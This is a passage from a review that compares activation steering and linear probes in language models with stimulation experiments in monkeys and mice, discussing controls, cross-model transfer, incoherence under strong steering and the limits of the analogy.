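Controls are easier to run in networks than in animals. Cox and colleagues could draw a fresh random vector for every question, and Sadeghi and Becker compared 14 directions at six strengths, whereas Gauld and colleagues had only about 23 threshold trials per session for each group of neurons they stimulated. A model can also process an identical prompt with and without steering, while an animal never repeats a trial in the same state. However, someone who tries many layers, strengths and vectors will find some that appear to work by chance. To guard against this, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best vector on one half of the held-out data and measured its advantage on the other.

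The hardest objection to the experiments in monkeys and mice is that the animals may have learned, over thousands of trials, to treat the perturbation as a cue. A language model cannot do this because its weights stay fixed during steering. Differences between individuals remain a problem. Monkeys with similar columns in MT seemed to rely on different ones, and Sadeghi and Becker found something comparable when they used a linear map to carry vectors from one model to another. Probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance in the new model, while difference-of-means vectors kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect. The models seemed to differ less in how they encode a concept than in how they respond to steering along it. But nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, and errors in the map may explain part of the loss.

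Stimulating brains and steering models both push activity into states it would not normally reach, which can cause phosphenes in people and incoherent text in models. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the model's most likely 2.5%. Large gains for other tokens occurred mostly when the text was incoherent. A flipped answer under strong steering may therefore show only that the model has stopped working properly.

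The main mismatches between decoding and behavior in the animal experiments have counterparts in networks. Low-capacity directions resemble those along which light shifted activity in a monkey's motor cortex without changing its reaches. Liu cites Nadaf (2026) on the reverse case, in which steering works along directions that probes cannot decode. Similarly, the mouse neurons with no whisker preference still influenced choices between the two sides.

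Most of the evidence from networks comes from open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller than the strongest current systems. Billa cites one result from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts and showed that these directions affect the model's behavior.

Sadeghi and Becker explicitly link steering to neuroscience, citing a brain imaging result by Haufe and colleagues to explain why a probe's weights need not be a good steering vector. Their link rests on the mathematics of decoding, not on stimulation experiments. Nwadike and colleagues mention research on people who monitor their own progress through a problem, but only as motivation. Mehrer and colleagues connected the fields in the other direction by simulating current in an artificial network to choose stimulation sites in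 monkeys.

Walsh and Barkett argue that a model can respond to the framing of a prompt without anything like the human mental process, so similar behavior is weak evidence of a similar cause. Likewise, null results from perturbing a language model and LIP may have unrelated explanations. For example, the push may have been applied at the wrong layer of the model, while another brain area may hold a copy of the LIP signal.

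A second objection is that linear directions fit naturally in a language model, where each layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers and a fixed matrix reads out the result, but higher brain areas may not use a linear readout. The formula r · p still holds for small pushes when the readout is nonlinear, but many of the pushes that change a model's answers are large, and the currents used in monkeys may be large too.
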